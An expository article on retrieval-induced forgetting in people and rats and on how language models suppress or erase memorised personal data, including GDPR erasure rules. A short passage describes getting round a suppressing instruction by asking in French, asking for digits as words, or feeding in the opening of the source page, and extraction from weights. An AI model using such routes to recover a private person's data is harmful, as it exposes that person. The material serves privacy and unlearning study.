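# Retrieval-induced forgetting and the suppression of memorised personal data in language models

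## Storage, retrieval and erasure in people and in language models

In retrieval-induced forgetting, people who practise recalling some items later find related items harder to recall, though the forgotten items appear to remain in memory. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can show something outwardly similar. They sometimes reproduce facts about real people from their training text, and a suitable instruction often makes them stop. Whether the human effect is a good model for this suppression depends on what remains afterwards in each case, and judging that requires being clear about what it means for a memory or a piece of personal data to be gone.

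Suppose a language model has memorised the phone number of a private person, Anna Berg, from an old club web page in its training text. A user who types "What is Anna Berg's phone number?" gets the correct number. After Berg complains, the operator (the company that offers the model to the public) adds a sentence to the instructions the model receives before every conversation, telling it never to give out her number. From then on, the model politely refuses to answer the question.

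Only the text that goes into the model has changed. The model's weights are identical to those from the day before the complaint, and if the operator deletes the sentence, the model will give the old answer again. Berg may still have what she wanted, as long as nobody finds another way to get the number.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists distinguished between having something in memory and being able to produce it long before anyone built a language model. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) demonstrated the distinction clearly in an experiment, reported in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. An item is available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cue at hand. To separate the two, the experiment needed groups that learned in the same way and differed only in how they were tested. Both groups would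 then start the test with the same material in memory, so any difference in recall would have to come from retrieval.

They tested 948 high-school students around Toronto and kept the records of 929. Each student heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The name of each category came before its words, as in "weapons", then "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember the words but not the category names. Half of each class then got a booklet with numbered blank lines, and the other half got one that listed the category names.

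The category names improved recall for all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16, a difference of 19.8 words or 126%. For the lists with several words per category, Tulving and Pearlstone also counted how many words students recalled from each category in which they recalled at least one word. The average was 2.32 in both groups, so students without the names recalled fewer words overall because they missed whole categories.

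A category name might only help people guess, since someone who remembers nothing of the list can still write "bomb" under "weapons". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against published tables of the words people most often give for each category. On the list of 24 words in six categories, students who were given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing should have made 0.16 of those correct, but the actual gain in correct words was 1.7. Language models need the same check, because a model can also guess a true fact without having memorised it.

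Every student then took a second test with the category names provided. Those who had been given the names from the start did no better than before (21.20 words on average, against 21.17). Those who had started with blank lines now produced more words on eight of the nine lists, though never as many as the other group. So within a few minutes, the same students wrote down words they had just failed to recall. Tulving and Pearlstone put little weight on this second test, since the first attempt could have altered what was available.

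If guessing is ruled out, successful recall proves that an item was available, whereas failed recall proves only that this cue did not retrieve it on this occasion. Recall can also vary from one occasion to the next. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment, from 1967, in which Tulving had people study a word list and tested their recall three times in succession. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. These results do not rule out permanent loss, and Tulving and Pearlstone left open the possibility that some words decay or that later material overwrites them.

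In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork turned the yes-or-no distinction into two quantities in their "new theory of disuse". Storage strength is how firmly an item has settled in memory and how well it connects with other memories. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, given the present cues. After forty years, the address of a childhood home can have high storage strength but low retrieval strength, while the number of tonight's hotel room can have low storage strength but high retrieval strength. In the theory, retrieval strength alone determines whether recall succeeds. Storage strength can be seen indirectly, for instance in how fast a person relearns something that seemed lost.

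The Bjorks also assumed that storage strength grows with study and use and never falls, while retrieval strength is limited, so that when one item gains some, others that share its cues lose some. Retrieval-induced forgetting fits this account well. But recall tests alone cannot establish that storage strength is permanent. If a person fails every test an experimenter can think of, the item may be gone, or the experimenter may not have found the right cue.

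### Weights, context and token probabilities

Researchers can investigate a language model more easily than a person because they can copy it, inspect it and retrain it. A model is a very long calculation whose result depends on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text, split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights.

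In use, the model receives a context containing the operator's instructions, the user's question and whatever part of the answer already exists. It uses the context and its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The context influences every step but does not change the weights, so the next user's conversation starts with the same weights.

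If x is the context, θ the weights and y an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x; θ) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

If each of the seven digits in Berg's number is one token, and the weights give each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole number with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the developer had never trained the model on the club page, each correct digit would have a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number about one in ten million. Memorisation is this difference in probability, and the file of weights has no entry for Berg that someone could look up and delete.

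The operator's instruction changes the model's input, x. This makes a refusal very likely and the number very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps one in a thousand each time somebody asks. Because the software draws tokens at random, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will never output the number. At one in a thousand, a user who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing the number at least once.

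### Memorised personal data

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, writes a piece of personal data as a triple of a person, a property and a value, here Anna Berg, phone number and the seven digits. A model has memorised the triple if it has learned the association well enough that someone can recover it by running the model. A model can also produce true personal information in two ways that removing memorised data would not prevent. It can read the number from the context if a user pastes the club page into the conversation, and it can infer personal details from other text. Staufer cites 2023 work by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

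To measure memorisation, Staufer took 243 properties of people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, ranging from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions. He turned them into more than 5,000 sentence templates and used these to test 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 200 people. He measured whether each model gave the true value a higher probability than false ones. Memorisation rose with a person's web presence and with model size.

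People with Wikidata entries are mostly better known than Berg, so these results apply more to minor celebrities than to her. Earlier work that Staufer summarises gives mixed evidence on the risk to a private number. Models are more likely to memorise rare strings of text word for word, which increases the risk for a number that appears in only one place. But removing duplicate pages from the training text substantially reduces memorisation, which suggests that a number on a single page is safer than one on fifty. Always choosing the most probable token also leaks less than drawing tokens at random. The 15 models date from 2025 or before, and the trend with size gives no reason to expect larger models to hold less personal data.

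### Four meanings of "removed"

When the operator tells Berg that it has removed her number, it could mean four things. The weakest is that the number is *unsaid*, meaning the model does not give it when someone asks for it plainly. A stronger claim is that it is *closed to questions*, meaning no question can obtain it, however devious or often repeated. A still stronger claim is that it is *closed to inspection*, meaning nobody can recover it even with a copy of the weights. The fourth is that it is *erased*, meaning the weights contain no more information about it than those of a reference model trained in the same way without the data in question.

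A model that withholds a number may still reveal it when asked in a different way. The instruction in Berg's case covers a direct request, but a user can instead ask for the number in French, ask for the digits as words, or type the opening of the club page and let the model continue it. Staufer notes that small changes of style, or a translation, can affect what such probing reveals.

Suppose the operator now adds a filter that blocks any output containing Berg's number in any form, and assume, generously, that the filter never fails. Users can no longer get the number by asking the model, but an employee or a thief with a copy of the weights can still get it by running the model without the filter or the instruction.

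A number can also be unrecoverable without being erased. Suppose the developer has retrained the model until no known method recovers the seven digits of Berg's number. The model may still refuse to discuss her number, though it would make one up for any other unknown name. That refusal reveals that Berg was in the training data and probably that somebody wanted her removed from it. Or the weights may still make the correct first three digits more likely than others. That isn't enough to recover the number, but it reduces the candidates from ten million to 10,000.

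The comparison with a reference model is needed because a simpler standard, such as requiring the right digits to have zero probability, would fail. A model trained without any information about Berg still gives them one chance in ten million, and a probability far below that would itself be a clue. If the number also appears on a second page that nobody asked the developer to remove, the reference model may well reproduce it, so a model could still produce the number after the club page's contribution is erased. Two training runs on the same data also rarely end in identical weights, so "indistinguishable" has to mean that the model falls within the ordinary spread of reference models. The practical drawback is the computation required, because each reference model has to be trained from the start.

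*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, uses the same standard but applies it only to outputs. It defines unlearning as bringing the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set, the data that someone wants removed. This definition admits methods that add text x₀ to the context and leave the weights θ unchanged, so that the answer comes from P(y | x, x₀; θ). An instruction that made the outputs match the retrained model's on every question would count as complete unlearning, even though no weight had changed. Determining what remains in the weights therefore requires comparing the weights as well.

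Ren and colleagues distinguish removal-intended methods from suppression-intended ones. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. The main one is gradient ascent, roughly training in reverse, which adjusts the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable. Suppression-intended methods restrict what the model outputs, even though the model may still encode the data. They include instructions and other additions to the context, output filters, and some methods that change the weights, such as training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

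Ren and colleagues point out that removing knowledge from a model requires changing its weights, because the knowledge is stored there. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal, however, and they also review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge behave like suppression in practice. The labels "removal" and "suppression" describe what a method's designers intended, and only tests on the resulting model can establish which one a method achieved.

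### The right to erasure

These differences have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, people can request deletion when an organisation no longer needs their data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have since withdrawn.

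The best-known use of the idea, in search engines, is closer to suppression than to erasure. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice established that people can have certain links removed from search results. According to Staufer, a request to Google must concern searches that contain the person's own name. The page itself can stay online, and other searches may still lead to it. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the remedy disables one cue and leaves the item available. That is reasonable for a company that only links to other people's pages. A model developer is in a different position if its own product contains the data, because the model has no index entry to delete.

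The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, first addresses whether a model's weights contain personal data in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In its view, personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though they no longer look like the original records. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, both of extracting personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and of obtaining them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to assume "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the technology available at the time.

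The Board thus wants personal data to be unobtainable with reasonable effort, whether by querying the model or by inspecting it. A suppressing instruction can help only against queries. The Board says the same of output measures in general, which may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without preventing direct extraction by someone with access to the model. It does not require the model to match a reference model, but it lists membership inference, which means finding out whether a person's data were in the training set, among the attacks that developers should test for. A model can fail that test even when Berg's digits cannot be recovered. The Board adds that passing the known tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

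This two-part test determines whether the GDPR applies to a model, but not what an operator must do when Berg invokes Article 17. The opinion is less specific about remedies. The Board lists techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the voluntary measures that can strengthen a developer's legal position, but does not rank removal against suppression. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the erasure of part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate.

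Not all regulators share the Board's starting point. Staufer reports that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that the weights contain statistical relations between tokens, not personal data. If they are right, the weights contain nothing to erase under Article 17, and only the outputs matter.

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would stop treating pseudonymised data as personal data for a company that has no means of re-identifying the people concerned, and would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI models on personal data.

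Another of the Commission's clauses puts the choice between removal and suppression into the text of the GDPR for special categories of data, such as health or religion. In the wording that CED (2026) reproduces, a developer who finds such data in a model "shall remove such data"; if removal takes disproportionate effort, the developer must instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is having to re-engineer a model to remove "memorised" data. The clause would not cover Berg's telephone number, because telephone numbers are not in the special categories.

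The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. A paper from the Council presidency suggested limiting the exception for sensitive data to cases where developers pick up such data incidentally. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the governments would also allow AI training on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. In the meantime, Article 17 applies as it stands.

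## Retrieval-induced forgetting: the experiments and their results

Tulving and Pearlstone changed what people could recall by changing the cues at the test. In retrieval-induced forgetting, the cues can stay the same, and what people recall depends on what they practised recalling beforehand. Psychologists already knew of a short-lived version called output interference, in which people recalling a list are less likely to produce an item the later its turn comes. In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) asked whether recalling some words could still impair recall of related ones later, after people had spent time on something else.

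### The three-phase experiment

In the study phase, 36 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, went through a booklet that paired a category with one of its members on each page. They had five seconds per page to relate the word to its category. Apart from filler pages, the booklet held 48 pairs, six from each of eight categories. Suppose these included Fruit–Orange, Fruit–Banana and Drink–Rum.

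In the practice phase, the students recalled half of the words from half of the categories. A page might show "Fruit Or___", and a student had ten seconds to complete it with a word from the booklet. They practised each of the twelve words three times, at growing intervals. Orange is a practised item. Banana is a competitor, because they practised other fruits but not banana. Rum is a baseline item, because they practised no drinks. The students then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task.

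The final test came as a surprise. Each page showed the name of a category, and the students had 30 seconds to write down every word they remembered from that category. They recalled 73.6% of the practised items, 48.4% of the baseline items and 37.5% of the competitors. They recalled fewer competitors than baseline items even though they had seen both equally often and practised neither. Differences in how easy the words were to remember cannot explain this result, because every word served equally often in each of the three roles across the students.

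The size of the effect is baseline recall minus competitor recall, here 10.9 percentage points. In Goodmon and Anderson (2011), people recalled 81% of practised items, 68% of baseline items and 55% of competitors, so the forgetting is 68 − 55 = 13 points. The 26-point gap between practised items and competitors also includes the benefit of practice (81 − 68 = 13). Comparing competitors with what the same people knew straight after studying would also count the words people forget in any 20 minutes. Baseline items go through the same delay, so subtracting competitor recall from baseline recall leaves only the loss that comes from practising related words.

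In the first experiment, students could write the words in any order and tended to put the practised ones first, so the loss might have arisen during the test as ordinary output interference. In a second experiment, with 48 students, Anderson and colleagues controlled the order by asking for one word at a time and giving its first two letters. Among common members of a category, such as Orange, competitors tested before the practised words were still recalled less often than baseline items in the same position (77.8% against 85.4%), so practice must have caused that loss before the test began. Recall was lower in the later position, at 71.5% for competitors tested after the practised words and 79.9% for baseline items. Less common members, such as Hickory for Tree, showed no loss. Across all words, the difference between competitors and baseline items (68.8% against 73%) was not statistically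 significant.

### Size and replication

*Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of 143 papers from before August 2012, with 512 separate samples of participants. It expressed each result as g, the difference between baseline and competitor recall divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average g was 0.35; by convention, 0.2 to 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the samples with recall in percentages, competitor recall was on average 8.5 percentage points below baseline.

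| Samples | Number | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Practised items could come first at the test | 256 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Order of recall controlled | 280 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Tests of cue independence | 67 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Restudy in place of retrieval practice | 17 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Practice at recalling the category name | 7 | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.71 |

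The average loss was 10.9 points in studies where participants could recall practised items first and 4.5 points in studies where researchers prevented this. The two groups of studies differed in other ways too, but much of the forgetting in the usual test, which leaves recall order free, probably happens during the test itself.

Murayama and colleagues think their overall average is too low because it includes experiments designed to prevent or reverse the forgetting. It may also be too low because practising some categories may make the unpractised ones harder to recall, which would lower the baseline. Selective publication would raise the average. They calculated that 56,111 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the average non-significant, so selective publication is very unlikely to have created the whole effect, but it could still have inflated its size.

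Two direct replications suggest that the original figures were too high. *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Rowland, Bates and DeLosh, 2014) reports two repeats of the first experiment, one with 72 students and twice as many categories, and one with 140 people recruited online and four categories. Both used common category members, for which Anderson and colleagues had found a loss of 15.7 points. The students recalled 45% of baseline items and 41% of competitors, and the online participants recalled 50% and 42%. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants in both replications could recall the words in any order, so output interference may account for some of even this smaller loss.

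The effect appears with many materials besides word lists, including pictures, videos, personality traits, movements and autobiographical memories. It also occurs in conversation. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009) found that when a speaker recalled some details of the 11 September attacks, listeners became worse at recalling related details the speaker had not mentioned.

Connected text is the main exception to retrieval-induced forgetting. Murayama and colleagues found practically no forgetting (g = 0.01) in seven samples of people who read a well-integrated passage, but they did find it (g = 0.25) in seven where people read a less integrated version, for instance with the sentences out of order. Retrieval practice can even improve memory for related facts. Rowland and colleagues describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which people read a passage about toucans and then either answered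 some questions about it or restudied the answers. Those who had answered the questions later did better on related questions they had not seen before. When facts support one another, recalling one can help people recall the others. Telling people to look for links between the words on a list can also prevent the forgetting.

Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. Several found no effect after 24 hours. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that it can last a week, though it vanished when people occasionally saw the unpractised items again during practice.

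### Cue independence

In a 2003 review, Michael Anderson named four properties of the effect that, in his view, show that practice inhibits the competitor itself. Other researchers hold that stronger rivals merely block it. One of the four properties is cue independence. In the standard experiment, students practise Orange with the cue Fruit and are later tested on Banana with the same cue. If practice only strengthened the link from Fruit to Orange, a cue unrelated to the practice, such as Monkey, should bring back Banana as easily as before. Bäuml (2008), in *Inhibitory Processes*, explains that if the memory of Banana itself had become weaker, recall should suffer whatever the cue.

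Anderson and Spellman (1995) tested this with overlapping categories, without telling participants about the overlap. Participants studied Blood and Tomato under Red, and Radish and Cracker under Food. Because a radish is also red, Radish could compete when they practised recalling Blood from the cue Red. At the test, the cue for Radish was Food, a category nobody had practised. Participants still recalled fewer words like Radish than in a comparison condition where the practised category did not overlap with the tested words.

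Rowland and colleagues tried to repeat one of these experiments with similar materials and 67 students, compared with 54 participants in the original. The study list might contain Cotton and Leather, two categories that both include clothes. The students recalled 50% of the words they were expected to forget and 52% of the baseline words. The confidence interval ran from a small-to-medium effect opposite to the prediction to a small effect in the predicted direction, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the original. The students also showed no ordinary retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling 56% of competitors and 52% of baseline words with the original cues, so the experiment could hardly reveal whether such forgetting carries over to new cues.

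Other groups have also failed to find the effect with independent cues. Across the 67 samples in the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.16, which is statistically significant but less than half the overall figure. The evidence favours cue independence, but an effect this small is easy to miss in an experiment with 60 or 70 people.

Hulbert and Anderson (2020) provide newer support in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, using pairs of unrelated words. Participants learned Moss–North and then Moss–Damp, and practised recalling Damp from Moss up to twelve more times. They were then tested on North, using either Moss or a new cue related to North together with North's first letters. Practising Damp also impaired recall of North with the new cue. In a second experiment, some participants only reread Moss–Damp, which caused no forgetting with the new cue.

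### Retrieval specificity

That comparison between recalling and rereading bears on another of Anderson's properties, that forgetting should result from trying to retrieve something and not from strengthening a memory by other means. Ciranni and Shimamura (1999) had one group practise retrieval and another restudy the complete pairs. Both groups remembered the practised items about equally well, but only the retrieval group forgot the competitors. In the meta-analysis, the 17 samples that restudied gave an average g of 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their results agreed closely with one another.

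A more refined version of the test has given less consistent results. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (2000) had people practise in the reverse direction, completing "Fr___ Orange" with the name of the category. This strengthens the link between Fruit and Orange, but Banana doesn't compete because the answer is Fruit. They found no forgetting of items like Banana. Others, including Jonker and MacLeod (2012) and Raaijmakers and Jakab (2012), did find forgetting. Murayama and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.37 across seven such samples, about as large as for ordinary retrieval practice, but with a very wide confidence interval. Whether a study controlled the order of recall did not explain the disagreement. Rereading thus does little harm to related memories, but recalling the category name sometimes impairs them, even though that task gives people no obvious reason to suppress other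 members of the category.

### Dependence on competition

If forgetting comes from overcoming competing words during practice, words that come readily to mind should be forgotten more than words that don't. Someone completing "Fruit Or___" may well think of Banana, but probably not of Guava. In their first experiment, Anderson and colleagues found a loss of 15.7 points for common category members and 6.3 points for uncommon ones. But each category contained either only common or only uncommon words, so the difference could have been due to the competing words or to the practised ones.

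A third experiment, with 64 students, separated the two. Some students saw mixed categories, with three common and three uncommon words in each, and practised either the common or the uncommon ones. At the test, students also received the first letter of each word as a cue. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the corresponding baseline items.

| Practised words | Competitors | Change in competitors | Gain in practised words |
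|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | −9.4 | +15.5 |
| Uncommon | Common | −9.5 | +17.3 |
| Common | Uncommon | +3.7 | +22.9 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | +8.8 | +19.8 |

Recall of common competitors fell by about nine and a half points, regardless of which words the students had practised. Recall of uncommon competitors did not fall and may have risen, though the rise was not quite statistically significant.

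*Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two studies that did not find this pattern. Williams and Zacks found equal forgetting for common and uncommon words, and Jakab and Raaijmakers (2009) varied the amount of competition in another way and found that it made no difference. Chu and colleagues suggest that Williams and Zacks gave people so much time, eight seconds to study each pair and ten to retrieve it, that the practised words became strong enough to block the others. But Anderson and colleagues had also allowed ten seconds for retrieval, so only the longer study time could explain the different result.

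Rowland and colleagues cite studies in which forgetting disappeared when the practised words and their competitors were very similar, perhaps because recalling one then helps a person recall the other. Forgetting is therefore most likely when related memories are close enough to compete but not so close that they support each other. This makes it hard to predict whether a given set of words will produce forgetting, and a researcher can too easily explain a failure afterwards by saying that the words competed too little or were too similar.

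### Independence from strengthening

The last property is that the amount of forgetting should not depend on how much the practised items gain. This matters to the dispute over causes because, as the Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* explains, if strong rivals block the competitors, stronger rivals should block them more. In the third experiment, the practised words gained most in the two conditions without any forgetting, the opposite of what blocking would predict.

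Storm and colleagues (2006) made successful practice impossible. Their participants saw cues such as "Fruit Wo___", which no fruit fits, so there was no practised word to strengthen. They still became worse at recalling the fruits they had studied. Searching memory for a word seems to be enough to cause this forgetting, even when the search fails.

Murayama and colleagues compared 173 samples and found that those with larger gains for practised items also showed more forgetting, with forgetting rising by 0.19 for each additional unit of g in the gain. They point out that output interference could produce this link, because people who can choose the order of recall tend to recall well-practised words first. Hulbert and Anderson draw on the same meta-analysis but conclude that strengthening and forgetting are usually uncorrelated. That may be true when researchers control the order of recall,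 but the two were correlated across the 173 samples as a whole.

### Differences between people

Retrieval-induced forgetting is fairly dependable as an average over a group, but a single person's score is not. In the first experiment each student had only 12 competitors and 24 baseline items. Suppose that every student had exactly the average chance of recalling each word, 37.5% for competitors and 48.4% for baseline items, and that chance decided the rest independently for each word. The standard deviation of a student's score would then be

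√(0.375 × 0.625 / 12 + 0.484 × 0.516 / 24) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points, for an effect of 11. About one student in four would show no forgetting or the reverse, although practice affected all of them equally. The same student could easily get quite a different score in a second session. Averaging over 36 students reduces the chance variation to about three points, which is why the group result can be clear when the individual ones are not.

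This noise makes it hard to tell whether some people are more prone to the effect than others. If the forgetting comes from a person's ability to hold back unwanted thoughts and responses, people who are better at this should forget more. Several studies, including Schilling, Storm and Anderson (2014), have found this relationship, while others have found equal forgetting in groups with different abilities. The kind of test also matters. Chu and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have shown normal forgetting when they recalled words from the category name, but none when the test gave them the word itself or its first letters.

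*High Working Memory Capacity Predicts Less Retrieval Induced Forgetting* (Mall and Morey, 2013) reports the opposite of what an inhibition account would predict. Mall and Morey tested 125 students in Groningen for working memory capacity, the ability to keep things in mind while doing another task, and compared the top and bottom thirds. The students studied uncommon words from overlapping categories, such as Sharp and Weapon. Those with low capacity forgot competitors in both the practised category and the overlapping one, but those with high capacity forgot them only in the overlapping one. Mall and Morey suggest that people with high capacity search their memory more narrowly, so fewer competitors come to mind and need inhibiting. The result may be specific to these materials, since uncommon words from categories that don't overlap usually cause little competition.

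Chu and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results by varying both competition and inhibitory ability. They measured ability with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Slower responses when the word and ink disagree indicate weaker inhibition. From 65 participants, they selected the 18 with the strongest inhibition and the 18 with the weakest. Both groups completed the standard study and practice phases and then took a recognition test, in which they judged whether each word was old or new.

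| Competition | Strong inhibition: baseline / competitors | Weak inhibition: baseline / competitors |
|---|---|---|
| High | 72.9% / 61.1% | 61.1% / 64.4% |
| Medium | 72.2% / 63.0% | 75.7% / 66.7% |
| Low | 77.1% / 72.2% | 64.6% / 65.7% |

With medium competition, both groups showed about nine points of forgetting. With low competition, neither showed significant forgetting. With high competition, only the group with strong inhibition showed forgetting, and Chu and colleagues conclude that the other group could not cope with such strong competition. The two groups might therefore show similar or different amounts of forgetting depending on the words in the experiment.

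The data support this conclusion only weakly. The crucial difference between the groups at high competition was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). It also came mostly from the baseline items, which the group with weak inhibition recognised much less often, while the two groups hardly differed on competitors. Chu and colleagues always used the same two categories, Crime and Body, as the baseline instead of rotating them with the practised ones. At medium competition the baseline words were also more typical of their categories than the competitors were, which could account for part of the nine points. The idea is otherwise reasonable, and a larger experiment that rotated the categories would test it better.

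### Forgetting in rats

Rats prefer to explore objects they have not seen before, so their behaviour shows whether they recognise an object. In *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain* (2018), Bekinschtein, Weisstaub and colleagues, including Michael Anderson, used this preference to adapt the three-phase experiment for rats. Twelve rats first explored two copies of object A in an arena and, 20 minutes later, two copies of object B in the same arena.

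For practice, each rat returned to the arena three times and found object A beside an object that it knew from elsewhere but had never met there. To prefer the other object, the rat had to remember that A belonged to this arena, and the rats did spend more time with the other object. B was the competitor. Half an hour after the last practice trial, the researchers placed B beside a completely new object and calculated

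discrimination index = (time with new object − time with old object) / total exploration time.

A rat that spends 20 seconds with the new object and 10 with the old one scores 0.33, while one that treats both as equally new scores about zero.

After practice with A, the rats scored about zero for B, as if they had never seen it. The same rats recognised the old objects well when they had spent the practice period in their home cages, and when they had explored other objects in the arena without meeting A or B again, so neither the passage of time nor the additional objects can explain why they failed to recognise B. They also still recognised A after practice, so they had not simply lost interest in new things.

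In a second experiment, the rats also met a new object, J, in the arena after practice. They recognised J normally and forgot only B, whose memory could have competed with A's during practice. If a strong memory of A blocked weaker memories of the arena, the rats should have forgotten J too. Rats that showed the strongest preferences during practice also tended to forget B most (r = −0.67), though with only twelve animals the confidence interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.04.

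Further experiments extended the parallel with people. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence nerve cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in controlling behaviour. Bekinschtein and colleagues also report that the forgetting was cue-independent. The arena was the cue, so a rat's failure to recognise B was not tied to the place where it had practised with A. They observed the effect in 88% of the rats.

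## Whether the forgotten memory is weakened, blocked or intact

A rat that explores object B as if it were new may have lost its memory of B, or may still have the memory but fail to use it. The same is true of a student who cannot recall Banana. Psychologists still disagree about what practice does to the memory trace, and *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a November 2026 review by Nair and Reddy, describes the mechanism of retrieval-induced forgetting as debated. The usual summary, which remains unsettled, is that practice suppresses the competitor without erasing it. *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation* (2022), for example, attributes the forgetting to "a temporary reduction in accessibility".

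### The inhibition account

According to the inhibition account, the cue "Fruit Or___" partly brings to mind several of the studied fruits, including Banana. These fruits compete with Orange, so the student suppresses them to retrieve it. The suppression outlasts the practice and leaves Banana's own representation harder to activate. Banana is therefore harder to recall at the final test, whether the cue is Fruit or any other word.

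This explains why restudy does little harm, why common members of a category tend to be forgotten most, and why a failed search is enough to cause forgetting. It is less clear what happens to the memory trace. In *Essays on the Concept of Inhibition*, by Anderson, Buzsáki and colleagues, Robert Bjork endorses a definition from 1883, in which an inhibited organ stops performing its functions "while the power to execute those functions is still retained". If the forgetting is inhibition in this sense, the memory survives by definition. But a suppressed trace and a partly destroyed one would both be harder to recall from every cue, so cue independence cannot distinguish between them.

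Some results are hard to reconcile with the inhibition account in any form. *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context* (Jonker, Seli and MacLeod, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people studied the names of pets, then saw the word "dog" and had to name a kind of dog, such as beagle. They had no reason to search through the other pets, so "cat" and "horse" should not have competed, but people still forgot those words. In another experiment, people studied body parts, some organs and some joints. When the practised words came from one of these groups and the competitors from the other, naming the group at the test eliminated the forgetting. An inhibited memory should have stayed hard to recall even with the more specific cue.

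Researchers cannot observe inhibition of a memory directly, so they infer it from forgetting, as Noreen and MacLeod (2015) point out in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* Noreen and MacLeod gave 87 students two tasks that supposedly measure inhibition. One was retrieval practice with impossible cues, and the other was the think/no-think task, in which people learn pairs of words and then try to keep the second word out of mind when they see the first. Both tasks caused forgetting, but students who forgot more on one did not forget more on the other. The tasks may involve different processes, or individual scores may be too noisy to reveal a common one.

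Brain recordings suggest that people exert some control over competitors. Nair and Reddy describe an experiment in which the competing memory involved only one half of the brain. During retrieval, alpha and beta waves grew stronger over that half, and the increase predicted how much people forgot. These waves often accompany inhibition in studies of attention. In a brain-imaging study, the competitor's activity pattern faded as people practised. Nair and Reddy consider such findings consistent with inhibition but not proof of it.

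*Stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduces conflict-induced forgetting* (2025) suggests that the front of the brain is involved in a closely related kind of forgetting, as the muscimol experiment did in rats. But a frontal region could influence the competition by supporting Orange, without acting on Banana.

### The interference account

Rowland and colleagues describe an older explanation, interference, in which people forget because retrieval fails, while the stored information stays as strong as it was. The best-known mathematical version is the Search of Associative Memory (SAM) model, which Raaijmakers and Shiffrin published in 1981. It divides recall into two stages. In sampling, the cue picks out one trace from those linked to it. In recovery, the person reconstructs the word from that trace. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue has sampled the right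 trace but cannot complete the recovery.

Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues (2009), in *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm*, use a simple form of the model:

P(recall) = P(sampling) × P(recovery once sampled)

P(sampling Banana) = s(Banana) / [s(Banana) + s(rivals) + 1]

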